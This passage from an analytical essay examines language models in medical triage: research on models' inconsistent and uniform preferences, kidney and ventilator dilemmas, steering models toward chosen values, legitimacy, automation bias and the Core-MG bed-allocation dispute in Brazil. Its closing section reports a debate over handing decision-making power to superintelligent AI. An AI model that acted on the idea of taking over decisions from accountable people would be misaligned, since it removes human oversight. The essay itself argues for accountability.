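Pokharel and colleagues recommend that an agency run a small test before committing to a model, in which the model makes all 435 comparisons between 30 people and the agency counts the circles. They also found that the proportion of circles stayed about the same as groups grew. This is expected, because they drew the smaller groups at random from the larger ones, and a random sample will on average contain the same proportion of circles. The finding therefore doesn't support their inference that the models' inconsistencies aren't concentrated among people with similar priority, but it does mean that a test on 30 randomly chosen people can give a fair estimate for the whole list.

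Some of the inconsistency may come from how the researchers read the answers. The models sometimes named one person as their decision but argued for the other in their explanation, so the researchers used a second model to work out which one was meant. Larger and newer models might form fewer circles, but even the best models fell well short of full coherence on Lazar's ladders, a related test.

The instructions for the housing comparisons also build a choice of principle into an apparently factual question. The models had to pick the more vulnerable household, defined as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years even after getting help. This definition favours the worst off. A household that will probably lose its home again despite the help may gain less from it than another household would, so an agency that wanted to prevent as much homelessness as possible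 might need to rank households differently.

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith devised the measure of circular preferences in 1940 to test human judges, but Pokharel and colleagues did not apply it to caseworkers or nurses. Many American communities have avoided circular preferences by scoring each household with a questionnaire, since numbers always have an order. The questionnaire that St. Louis used is now out of favour because it predicts outcomes poorly and researchers have found racial bias in it.

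## Choices on which reasonable people disagree

Better models may form fewer circular preferences and ignore irrelevant labels, but they can't end the disagreement about Ana and Ben. People who accept the same figures still disagree over whether her extra years outweigh his better chance. This is reasonable disagreement, which persists among informed people who argue in good faith. A machine used in such cases could follow the majority, reproduce the spread of views, draw lots, decline to choose, or apply values set by an accountable body. Without instructions on how to handle the disagreement, most models in recent tests used none of these methods by design and gave the same answer repeatedly.

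### Who gets the kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models for their opinions on pairs of imaginary patients who both needed the only available kidney, and took people's opinions from earlier studies. The patients differed in age (from 18 to 90), in how much they drank before diagnosis (none, one or two drinks a day), and in how many dependants they had (none, one or two). Nine of the 14 pairs differed in only one of these attributes. The other five differed in several, such as a 55-year-old drinker with two dependants and an 18-year-old non-drinker with none. Each model went through the 14 pairs 60 times, and could see its earlier answers from the same run.

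People chose against the majority in 17.31% of their responses. For the eight models the researchers tabulated, the figure ranged from 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The paper's detailed results indicate that a model's "majority" is its own usual choice, so the figure measures how much the model's answers vary, not how often they differ from people's. For example, when the patients differed only in their number of dependants, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer, contrary to most people, and those answers counted as majority choices.

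The models mostly agreed with people that younger patients and lighter drinkers should come first, but they differed over whether age or drinking mattered more. In a second experiment, 289 people and 30 runs of each model compared eight types of patient, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age first, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank frequently and had had cancer. DeepSeek's models consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or cancer history. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the rare drinker. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see their earlier answers and age first when they couldn't.

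In a third experiment, the models sided with the majority on pairs where over 90% of people agreed, but often sided with the minority where people were divided.

Dickerson and colleagues also offered the models a coin flip. The 14 pairs came from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), in which 62 people had the same option and used it in 275 of 930 responses, or about 30%. The models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference to a few models, but indecision remained rare.

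The human answers in this comparison came from lay participants with "no specified medical training", according to Penn State's announcement, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026). Some news reports described it as a comparison with doctors, and the headline of Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) said that AI disagreed with "human doctors". Transplant doctors' answers might be closer to the models' than the participants' were, or further away.

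Training on human decisions made language models better at predicting them. The researchers trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on another ten from each person. Accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77% when people had to choose a patient, and from 41–46% to 56–66% when they could flip a coin instead. A decision tree, a simple flowchart of rules learned from the same data, did about as well as the best language model. Perfect accuracy was probably impossible, because the input didn't identify who had made each decision.

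The trained models also began to flip coins, but they did not learn when people are undecided. More than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

### How steady people are

Comparing one model with a crowd exaggerates the difference, because one person asked the same question repeatedly would also tend to give the same answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people about the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, the 82 participants stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time on pairs about which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs.

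In one of the controversial pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited two years longer and would be able to work more. About 63% of responses favoured the first patient. Someone who gives the same answer in 86% of sessions will give different answers in two randomly chosen sessions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), which researchers can't detect if they ask only once.

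Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on harder pairs. Many relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps because they were tired. A machine should learn from their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second. Researchers can't tell which case applies from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues want them to collect people's reasons too.

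All the participants were laypeople judging hypothetical patients, and doctors may be more consistent. But the results suggest that some of the variation in people's answers comes from individuals being inconsistent, which a machine has less reason to copy than disagreement between people.

### Blaming patients without penalising them

A model can agree with people about a patient's responsibility and still allocate a kidney differently. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Only one kidney was available for two patients. One patient had no history of harmful behaviour, while the other's heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet had contributed to the illness. People and models rated the second patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, averaging 4.42 and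 4.43 out of 5.

Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the first patient, while models with reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and models without it 24.7%. The models mostly chose to decide at random. They also rated deciding by behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 out of 7). The exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the first patient, and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave the kidney to the second in about a fifth of trials.

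This seems to contradict the kidney study, in which models favoured lighter drinkers and avoided the coin flip. The wording of the random option doesn't explain the difference, because models still chose that option when Hosseini and colleagues called it a coin flip. They suggest the difference comes from the cases. Their two patients were otherwise identical, and the behaviour didn't affect the medical prospects, so models could separate them only by blame. In the kidney study, a model could have taken drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good. A hospital that wants to know whether a model penalises drinkers would need to test both kinds of case.

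The models also made more allowance than people did for a patient's ignorance of the risks. Models without reasoning chose the first patient 37.4% of the time when the second had known the risks and 12.6% of the time when the second had no easy way to find out, while people's answers hardly changed.

The models' position is consistent. Someone can hold a smoker responsible for smoking and still think a hospital shouldn't treat it as a reason to let him die. Persad and colleagues accept giving priority for past conduct in only a few cases, and Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing the difference, not endorsing the human view. A developer who trained the models to match the majority here would adopt a principle that many ethicists reject.

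### Models and physicians

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared models with doctors on 50 dilemmas from fields including psychiatry, palliative care and transplants. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options. Twenty-five physicians, mostly from American academic hospitals, answered each dilemma once, and 12 models answered each one ten times.

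In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. Its written explanation usually discussed values on both sides. A doctor who read such an explanation might think the choice was a close one for the model, when it would have made the same recommendation almost every time.

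To estimate what lay behind the choices, Chandak and colleagues labelled each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral (0) towards four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. For each value they subtracted the second option's label from the first's, giving a difference Δ. They then found the weights *w* that best fitted

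log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*<sub>A</sub>Δ<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>Δ<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>N</sub>Δ<sub>N</sub> + *w*<sub>J</sub>Δ<sub>J</sub>,

where *p* is how often someone chose the first option, and converted the weights into shares of 100%.

The physicians as a group gave autonomy a 43.7% share. Eight of the 12 models were within the range of individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. These shares are rough, because when other physicians relabelled the options, the most important value stayed the same for only six models, although the models' ranking by distance from the physicians changed little. The results may not carry over to a ventilator shortage, because respecting patients' wishes can't settle a choice between two people who both want the same ventilator.

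### Five ways to handle a divided opinion

Suppose 55 of 100 informed people would give the ventilator to Ana and 45 would give it to Ben, and a hospital has to choose between many such pairs of patients.

A machine that follows the majority overrules as few people as possible in each case, but it gives every ventilator to patients like Ana, although nearly half of those consulted would have chosen Ben. The majority may also depend on how the question was asked. McElfresh and colleagues imagine a vote among 16 people. If everyone has to choose, X wins by 10 to 6. If voters may say they are undecided, seven do, and Y leads by 5 to 4. Majority preferences can also form a cycle when every voter is consistent. If one committee member ranks the patients Ana, Ben, Chloe, a second ranks them Ben, Chloe, Ana, and a third ranks them Chloe, Ana, Ben, then two of the three prefer Ana to Ben, two prefer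 Ben to Chloe, and two prefer Chloe to Ana.

Reproducing the spread would mean choosing Ana 55% of the time and Ben 45%. The minority's view would have some influence, and patients like Ben would have a real chance. But the machine would treat similar cases differently, and Ben's family might learn that he lost because the machine happened to sample the other opinion. It would also match a randomly chosen person's choice slightly less often than majority rule does (0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%, against 55%), and it would copy people's prejudices and passing moods along with their considered views. Dickerson and colleagues recommend showing users several plausible recommendations and how often each comes up. A doctor would then know that the choice is contested, but would still have to make it.

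Drawing lots gives Ana and Ben equal chances and suits claims that are on a par, in Ruth Chang's sense. A divided public is weak evidence of that, though. The 55 may be sure of Ana and the 45 sure of Ben, with nobody thinking that their claims are close. People also choose a coin for different reasons. McElfresh and colleagues list options that are too similar, options that are both very good or both very bad, and options that are each better in some respect. They compared the people who could flip a coin with 60 others who had to pick a patient:

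| Response | Coin available | Forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient favoured by the majority | 62% | 83% |
| Other patient | 8% | 17% |
| Coin flip | 30% | – |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the majority's patient. Many people who chose the coin therefore seem to have had a leaning they didn't want to act on. A hospital would lose that information if it treated every undecided answer as a tie. If it wants a lottery, it should run the draw outside the language model, because models are bad at choosing randomly.

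Abstaining passes the case to a person, who may have information that the machine lacks. If a machine had abstained whenever no option had more than 70% support among Chandak and colleagues' physicians, it would have handed back 24 of the 50 dilemmas. These dilemmas were chosen to be hard, so the share in ordinary work would be smaller. But until staff find someone to decide, a scarce ventilator stays with whoever already has it, or sits unused while both patients get worse. Abstention would therefore need a time limit and a default, such as a lottery if nobody responds within five minutes.

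The last option is for an accountable body, such as a hospital board or a health ministry, to choose the values beforehand. The machine can then treat like cases alike, and Ben's family can find out which rule went against him and who adopted it. They may still think the rule is wrong, and the body may not represent the people it affects. The body also can't anticipate every case, but it can use the other methods too, for example by using a rule for large differences, a lottery for small ones, and referral to a person for cases nobody foresaw. Emanuel and colleagues already recommend a lottery between patients with similar prognoses. This seems the best of the five options for a crisis, provided the body has the authority to decide.

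### A hundred hospitals and one model

Suppose 100 hospitals each meet ten pairs of patients like Ana and Ben. If the committees at 55 hospitals favour patients like Ana and those at the other 45 favour patients like Ben, 550 ventilators go to the first group and 450 to the second. If all the hospitals use one model that favours patients like Ana, all 1,000 go to the first group. No hospital would then choose patients like Ben, even though the model's choice may be reasonable and may even be the more popular one.

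Uniformity also means that a bad rule affects every hospital at once. Suppose 100 hospitals either each have their own committee or all use one model, and any committee or model has a 10% chance of weighing claims in a way that is seriously unfair to disabled patients. On average, ten hospitals will have an unfair rule in either case. If the committees are independent, the chance that more than 20 hospitals have one is less than 1 in 1,000. With one model, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all 100 do. Real committees copy each other's protocols, so their risk of widespread unfairness would lie somewhere in between.

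Chandak and colleagues call the use of one model everywhere a "deployment monoculture". They found no significant difference between the variation in values among the 12 models and that among the physicians, so hospitals could preserve some variety by buying different models. But a patient's case would normally be assessed only by the local hospital's model. A hospital could use several models as a jury, but choosing the models and deciding how to count their votes would also involve value judgements.

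Uniform treatment is also a kind of fairness. If hospital committees decide differently, Ben's survival depends on where the ambulance takes him, and richer or better-informed families may manage to get to a more favourable hospital. Ben's family could fairly object that a hospital ten miles away would have given him the ventilator. A national protocol would remove that difference, as a shared model would, and many people would welcome it.

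Differences between committees' rules are useful mainly because they let doctors and patients see that other rules are possible. Comparing death rates at the committees' hospitals wouldn't show which committee had weighed patients' claims correctly.

The case against using a single model everywhere depends less on uniformity than on how the model's values came about. A national protocol has known authors and a published text that people can challenge. Perhaps nobody chose a commercial model's default triage values, and an update could change them without the hospital noticing. When the same values apply everywhere, it matters more that someone has examined them and can correct them.

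### Steering a model towards chosen values

Once a body has chosen its values, engineers have to get the model to apply them. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of doing this without retraining. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 medical triage scenarios, each testing one of six attributes of a decision-maker. They labelled the options by whether someone high or low in that attribute would choose them.

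The researchers first described the attribute and the level they wanted in the model's instructions. They then added a form of voting. The model answered five times with instructions for the desired level and five times with instructions for the opposite level. Each answer for the desired level counted as a vote for the option the model chose, and each answer for the opposite level counted as a vote against it.

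Suppose the target is high fairness. With high-fairness instructions, a model chooses option X three times and Y twice. With low-fairness instructions, it chooses X all five times. Subtracting the low-fairness count from the high-fairness count gives X a score of 3 − 5 = −2 and Y a score of 2 − 0 = 2, so the system chooses Y, even though the model chose X more often under both instructions. The voting corrects for a tendency to choose X and selects the option that the high-fairness instructions made more likely.

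Llama 2 13B was the best of the four small models tested. Its accuracy on high targets rose from 49.4% to 79.6% with instructions alone and to 83.0% with voting. On low targets, it rose from 50.6% to 76.1% and then to 86.4%. The method doesn't work with every model. Falcon 7B's accuracy on high targets fell from 60.6% to 46.5%.

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, built a system for comparing such methods side by side. In one of its scenarios, a car has injured a thief and, less severely, a person who tried to stop him. Without steering, Mistral 7B chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers set moral desert to high, it chose to treat the other person first, citing greater "moral merit".

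They tested four newer models with instructions alone. They also tested Kaleido, a model that rates how relevant a value is to each option and whether the option supports it. The table gives the results for the largest of the four models and the larger version of Kaleido.

| Attribute | What a high setting favours | Scenarios | Llama 3.3 70B | Kaleido-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Keeping to the rules | 3 | 83.3% | 100% |
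| Fairness | Ignoring identity, status and past actions | 6 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Risk aversion | Avoiding uncertain outcomes | 8 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Continuing care | Staying with current patients | 12 | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Moral desert | Rewarding good conduct | 12 | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Utilitarianism | The best result for the whole group | 21 | 73.8% | 83.3% |

Without steering, a model scores about 50%, because it gives the same answer whether the target is high or low, and that answer can be right for only one of them. The steered scores are clearly better, but some come from very few cases. Kaleido's 100% for protocol focus, for example, means six correct answers, from three scenarios with two targets each.

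Models would be harder to steer in real triage than in these scenarios, which each test one attribute and have labels that their writers meant to be obvious. Choosing between Ana and Ben requires an exact balance between considerations, such as how many life-years are worth 0.15 of a life, and a setting of "high utilitarianism" doesn't specify one. Yamin and colleagues gave models an exact ratio between two kinds of error, and some models moved only part of the way towards it.

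The definitions also involve ethical choices. In this dataset, fairness means ignoring people's past actions when setting their priority, while moral desert means taking those actions into account. A hospital that set both to high would give the model contradictory instructions, and whoever resolved the conflict would be deciding whether a thief should get lower priority for having stolen.

Steering therefore leaves the ethical choice to whoever sets the values, and it works for bad values as well as good ones. Under the dataset's definition, a decision-maker with low fairness may favour friends, members of their own group or people of high status. On average, Llama 2 13B matched low targets at least as accurately as high ones, so a supplier might be able to steer a triage system towards high-status patients as easily as away from them.

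## Who may decide and who answers for the result

Suppose an engineer at the company that supplies a hospital's triage software thinks the hospital's protocol gives too little weight to the years patients have left. She increases that weight in an update and tells nobody. The software then recommends Ana for the last ventilator instead of Ben. Choosing Ana may be sound, but Ben's family could still object that nobody gave the engineer the right to decide.

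Their objection concerns legitimacy, which is the right to make a decision that binds other people. Legitimacy does not depend on whether the decision is sound, so an elected minister can have the right to adopt a bad rule. It matters most where people reasonably disagree. People who would have chosen Ben may accept the choice of Ana because a body that answers to them chose the rule openly, but they are unlikely to accept it just because it is correct.

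A hospital can usually improve its ranking without bypassing the board, because the engineer could take her figures to the board and the board could adopt her weights. Someone who cares mainly about survival could still argue that Ben's family wants him alive, and that a better ranking is better whoever imposes it. But a conflict between survival and the board's authority is hard to avoid only when there is no time to ask. Even then, acting without authority is easier to defend when it corrects a mistake everyone would recognise, such as giving a ventilator to a patient who doesn't need one, than when it settles a choice like the one between Ana and Ben.

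### Conditions for legitimacy

Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed the best-known conditions in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), writing about American insurers that refuse to pay for treatments. The insurer must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. Fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money. Patients must be able to challenge decisions, and the insurer must revise its rules when new evidence or arguments appear. Someone must also enforce these conditions.

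A machine can help make the basis for allocation decisions public. Anyone can print a points score and recalculate a patient's total, whereas a doctor's private judgement is much harder to inspect. A language model's own weighting is harder to publish than a points score, because nobody wrote down how much a year of life counts against a better chance of survival. A hospital could estimate such trade-offs from the model's answers, as Yamin and colleagues did for emergency referrals, and publish the results, but it would then have to decide whether to endorse those trade-offs.

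An appeal can challenge either the facts about a patient or the rule used to rank patients. Ana's family might point out that her record gives her age as 82 when she is 28. A machine could correct the entry and rank the patients again in seconds, probably faster than any committee. Ben's family might instead argue that age should not count at all. A language model could summarise their case fairly, but it has no right to change the hospital's policy unless someone with authority grants it. In a ventilator shortage, an appeal against the rule will probably come too late for Ben, though it could still help patients who arrive next week.

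Only an institution can meet the last condition. A court can order a health ministry to release documents or pay compensation, and voters can remove the minister. A developer can withdraw a faulty model, but someone has to be able to make the developer do it.

Human decision-makers often fall short too. Of the 21 COVID-19 guidelines that Aquino and colleagues reviewed, nine listed their authors but gave no other account of their development, and only four provided for continuing revision. Five described their development in detail. Queensland's guideline, for example, was developed in consultation with organisations representing Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, disabled people and older people. A hospital that replaces a secretive committee with a published score could therefore gain legitimacy, provided a proper body adopts the score.

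### The responsibility gap

Even a properly authorised system will make mistakes, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could rightly take the blame for them. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. A learning system draws its own patterns from data, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict what it will do in every case. The machine can't take the blame either, because it can't feel remorse or be punished. So if it ranks a patient too low and she dies, her family may have nobody to blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons and concluded that armies should not use them.

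The software company can foresee that its model will underrate some patients, measure how often, and decide whether to sell it anyway. It can't know that the model will underrate a particular patient on a particular day, so the argument that nobody is responsible is strongest for a single mistake. The hospital chooses to buy the model, sets the values it should apply, and can test it on local records. A supervisor can watch its results and switch it off. All of them can accept these duties in writing before the first patient arrives, so that it is clear what each must answer for.

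Answering for a result also doesn't always require personal blame. In October 2026, the state court of Minas Gerais in Brazil upheld an award of R$140,000 to the four children of a woman with aggressive leukaemia. She had died in an urgent care unit in the city of Juiz de Fora while waiting for a specialist hospital bed, although a judge had ordered her urgent transfer. *Mulher morre esperando leito em UPA de JF e TJMG determina indenização* (2026) reports that the state and the city must pay, subject to appeal. The woman had entered the unit in 2022, so no AI system was involved. But a court could make the same authorities pay for failing to provide a bed in time, whether a clerk or a program had ranked the patient.

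Even when everyone has worked carefully, a patient may still die because of an error that nobody could have predicted. Perhaps nobody then deserves blame, but the same can happen when a careful doctor relies on a faulty blood test. The family would still be entitled to an explanation and perhaps compensation, and the hospital can provide both.

A hospital that decides in advance who answers for the result may choose the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), described how blame for failures of automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. The operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. A night doctor who must approve each ranking in 30 seconds is in that position. It is fair to hold her responsible for the rankings only if she has the time, information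 and power to change them.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap has some value when every option involves a serious moral loss, because handing the choice to a machine can spare people some of the burden of making it. A doctor who has chosen between two dying patients may feel guilty for years, so this would be a real benefit, but mainly for bedside staff. The people who chose the machine's values have still made the tragic choice, and they may have had to make it because someone bought too few ventilators.

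### Why human confirmation is a weak safeguard

Hospitals and governments often respond to these worries by promising that a person will confirm every decision. This gives the family someone to question, but it makes decisions safer only if the person notices when the machine is wrong.

People often follow automated advice even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of computer advice and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans shown with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

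Explaining a biased model's output may not stop clinicians from being misled by it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It fell from that level by 11.3 percentage points with a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when images also showed which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

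These were diagnostic tasks, and doctors might be more suspicious of a machine that tells them to let someone die. They might also overrule it too often. Suppose a system ranks 1,000 pairs of patients and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers who catch half of those mistakes but wrongly overturn 3% of the 950 correct rankings would remove 25 errors and add about 28. The hospital would end up with about 53 errors instead of 50, each signed off by a reviewer.

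To find out whether its reviewers help, a hospital can record their choices before they see the machine's and compare both with an agreed protocol. It can also plant some wrong recommendations in a training exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that agencies should have to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

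With a few minutes per case, a doctor can check that the record matches the patient, that the vital signs are recent and that the software has not missed something obvious, such as a supply convoy due in the morning. She can't also decide how to weigh life-years against a better chance of survival, and if she tried, the patient's priority would depend on who was on duty. The board should decide that before the crisis, and auditors can check samples of decisions afterwards. The doctor still needs the power to stop a transfer or reopen a case when the software has the facts wrong.

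### Core-MG and the death of Rebeca Molina

Minas Gerais has tried such an arrangement on a large scale. On 19 May 2026, its health department replaced SUSfácil, the platform that had managed requests for public hospital beds since 2006, with Core-MG. The newspaper Estado de Minas (2026) reported that the new platform uses AI and that a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte developed it. In March, health secretary Fábio Baccheretti had told journalists that AI would organise information and not replace the doctor, according to the state's news service, Agência Minas.

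Hospital staff enter a patient's details in mandatory fields, and the system produces priority indicators and a first classification. Doctors known as regulators then reassess each request by severity, clinical criteria and available beds (Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*). So the official design includes human confirmation. The announcement doesn't give the formula behind the indicators or specify whether people wrote it or a model learned it.

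Two weeks after the launch, 32-year-old Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina went into hospital with what seemed to be gallstones. Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* relays this account from the Brazilian news outlet MG1. Her condition deteriorated quickly at a hospital in the small municipality of São João Nepomuceno. Her family says she waited five days for an intensive care bed, even though they went to court to speed up the transfer. She got a bed about 300 kilometres away and died within hours of reaching it.

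Molina's family alleges that Core-MG scored her too low. Her twin sister, the lawyer Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, said Molina should have been a 10 but "the system only accepted her as a 6.8". *Woman’s Death Blamed on Hospital’s AI System* (Wilkins) quotes Furtado more fully. She said that patients scoring 6.9 or 8 would go ahead of her sister, and that her sister's score would not rise as new test results came in. She also said that doctors could no longer decide for themselves whether a patient was seriously ill, because the decision now belonged to "the Core".

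The health department replied that Core-MG had not fundamentally changed the criteria for managing patients' care or finding beds. It said that Molina's request had entered the system immediately, and that the choice of bed depends on a patient's clinical needs as well as on distance. 24tv.ua's *Больничный ИИ обвиняют в смерти пациентки* says the department added that the system only automated existing protocols. That is a stronger claim than the one in Wilkins's article, which 24tv.ua cites as its source.

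Neither Gizmodo nor Wilkins reports an official finding that the score was wrong or that the delay killed her. The listed cause of death was septic shock, and according to the family, doctors were still investigating whether another cause, such as botulism, had contributed. The 10 is the family's own assessment. The software may have underrated her, the hospital may have entered incomplete information, the patients ahead of her may have been sicker, or no suitable bed may have been available for anyone with her needs. Investigators could distinguish these possibilities with a log of what the hospital entered and when, the scores of the patients who went first, the beds that were free, and what the regulating doctors did with her case.

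Even if the state's reply is accurate, it does not settle the matter, because unchanged criteria can produce a different ranking if the software reads a test result differently or a form has no field for an important symptom. But the reply is relevant to the complaint about autonomy. Under SUSfácil, 13 regional centres already controlled access to beds, so a doctor in a small hospital did not have the final say then either. Both sides could be right about human control. A doctor may have reviewed Molina's case, as the official procedure requires, while the doctors who could see her were unable to change the result.

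The state's figures allow a rough estimate of how much time doctors had to review each request. *Prefeitura cobra Estado após mudança em sistema de regulação provocar superlotação* (2026) reports that, according to the department, more than 200 doctors analyse cases and decide where patients go. If 200 doctors each worked 40 hours a week, they would have 8,000 hours for roughly 31,500 requests (4,500 a day), or about 15 minutes per request. That is enough to read a record properly, but the doctors also have to look for beds and reassess patients who wait for days. The state has also acknowledged that staff without a medical degree did some of the work related to regulation. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) reports that the deputy health secretary, Poliana Lopes, said this was not the department's current model.

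### Who could challenge Core-MG

Public prosecutors had gone to court over the new system before Molina fell ill, arguing that the state had introduced it abruptly, that existing records could not be transferred automatically, and that the software had been developed without the normal competition for contracts. On 22 May a judge, Wenderson de Souza Lima, ordered the state to suspend it and bring back SUSfácil. The president of the state court lifted that order because he found no concrete proof of a general collapse in care and thought that switching back at once could cause more instability. On 9 June the city of Juiz de Fora brought its own case, asking that the state restore the normal flow of patients and investigate the effects of the change (*Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026)).

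The court president ruled on whether to stop the system while the case continued, so his decision did not establish that the system ranks patients well. His worry about a second abrupt change was reasonable. It also shows why a review after launch is a poor substitute for one beforehand, because once a state has moved every hospital to a new system, going back may be dangerous even if the new system is worse. The State Health Council says the department did not follow its recommendation to start in regions with less demand.

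At a legislative hearing on 1 July, a regulating doctor, Airton Carlos da Silva, said that the regulators had taken no part in developing the tool and had received too little training. He also said that some patients had gone to hospitals not equipped to treat them. A prosecutor said her office could not see how many patients had died while waiting for a bed. The department had said in May that it had tested the system before launch and that no failure had compromised its operation.

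By then the government had reported that deaths in Core-MG's first month were 36% lower than in the same period of 2025, although daily requests had risen from about 2,500 to 4,500. Average waiting times had also fallen. If the figures are right, the system may have saved many lives, and one death would be weak evidence against it. But the announcement gives neither the number of deaths nor how the department counted them, and new software can change which deaths are recorded. A milder infection season could also lower the number. Giving the prosecutors the underlying data would let someone outside the department check the figures.

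The arrangement met some of Daniels and Sabin's conditions. An elected government adopted Core-MG, and courts and legislators could question it. But the people who used it had little say in its design, and neither Molina's family nor the prosecutors had the information they needed to challenge it effectively.

### European and German law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they triage emergency patients, assess emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances, firefighters and police. Suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and keep logs. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Anyone significantly affected by a high-risk system's decision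 can ask the hospital to explain the system's role.

The Act's original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't specify whether to save the most lives or the most life-years. A supplier could comply with all of its duties under the Act and still need someone else to set the priorities.

In Germany, the power to make triage rules for a pandemic lies mainly with the 16 states. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that lawmakers must protect disabled people from discrimination if intensive care ran short in the pandemic, and the federal parliament responded in 2022 with a triage statute. Doctors could allocate scarce intensive care only according to patients' current, short-term chances of survival, and could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another with better chances. Intensive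 care and emergency doctors challenged the statute, and the court struck it down in a decision published in November 2025. It held that the rules restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to make them, because they dealt with the consequences of a pandemic and not with controlling the disease.

The court found that the wrong parliament had passed the statute. It did not decide whether short-term survival is a fair criterion. A German hospital that had built the federal rule into its software would have needed a new legal basis for the rule, however well the software worked.

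### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about a much larger transfer of authority. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, 2026). It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

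Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The companies compete, so each has a reason to present itself as the safer choice, but none of the three leaders publicly argued for giving up human control, and their stated positions are closer than the headline suggests.

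Amodei's distinction is harder to apply to triage than to driving. Passengers tell a car where to go, and people largely agree on what counts as arriving safely. A model that ranks patients under a hospital's published protocol is completing a task in much the same sense. But if the protocol doesn't cover the choice between Ana and Ben, and the same model makes that choice in every hospital in the country, its way of choosing is in effect a national policy. A doctor could confirm each ranking, as Wang and Altman would presumably want, and still nobody would have decided what that policy should be.

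## Which crisis decisions would be affected

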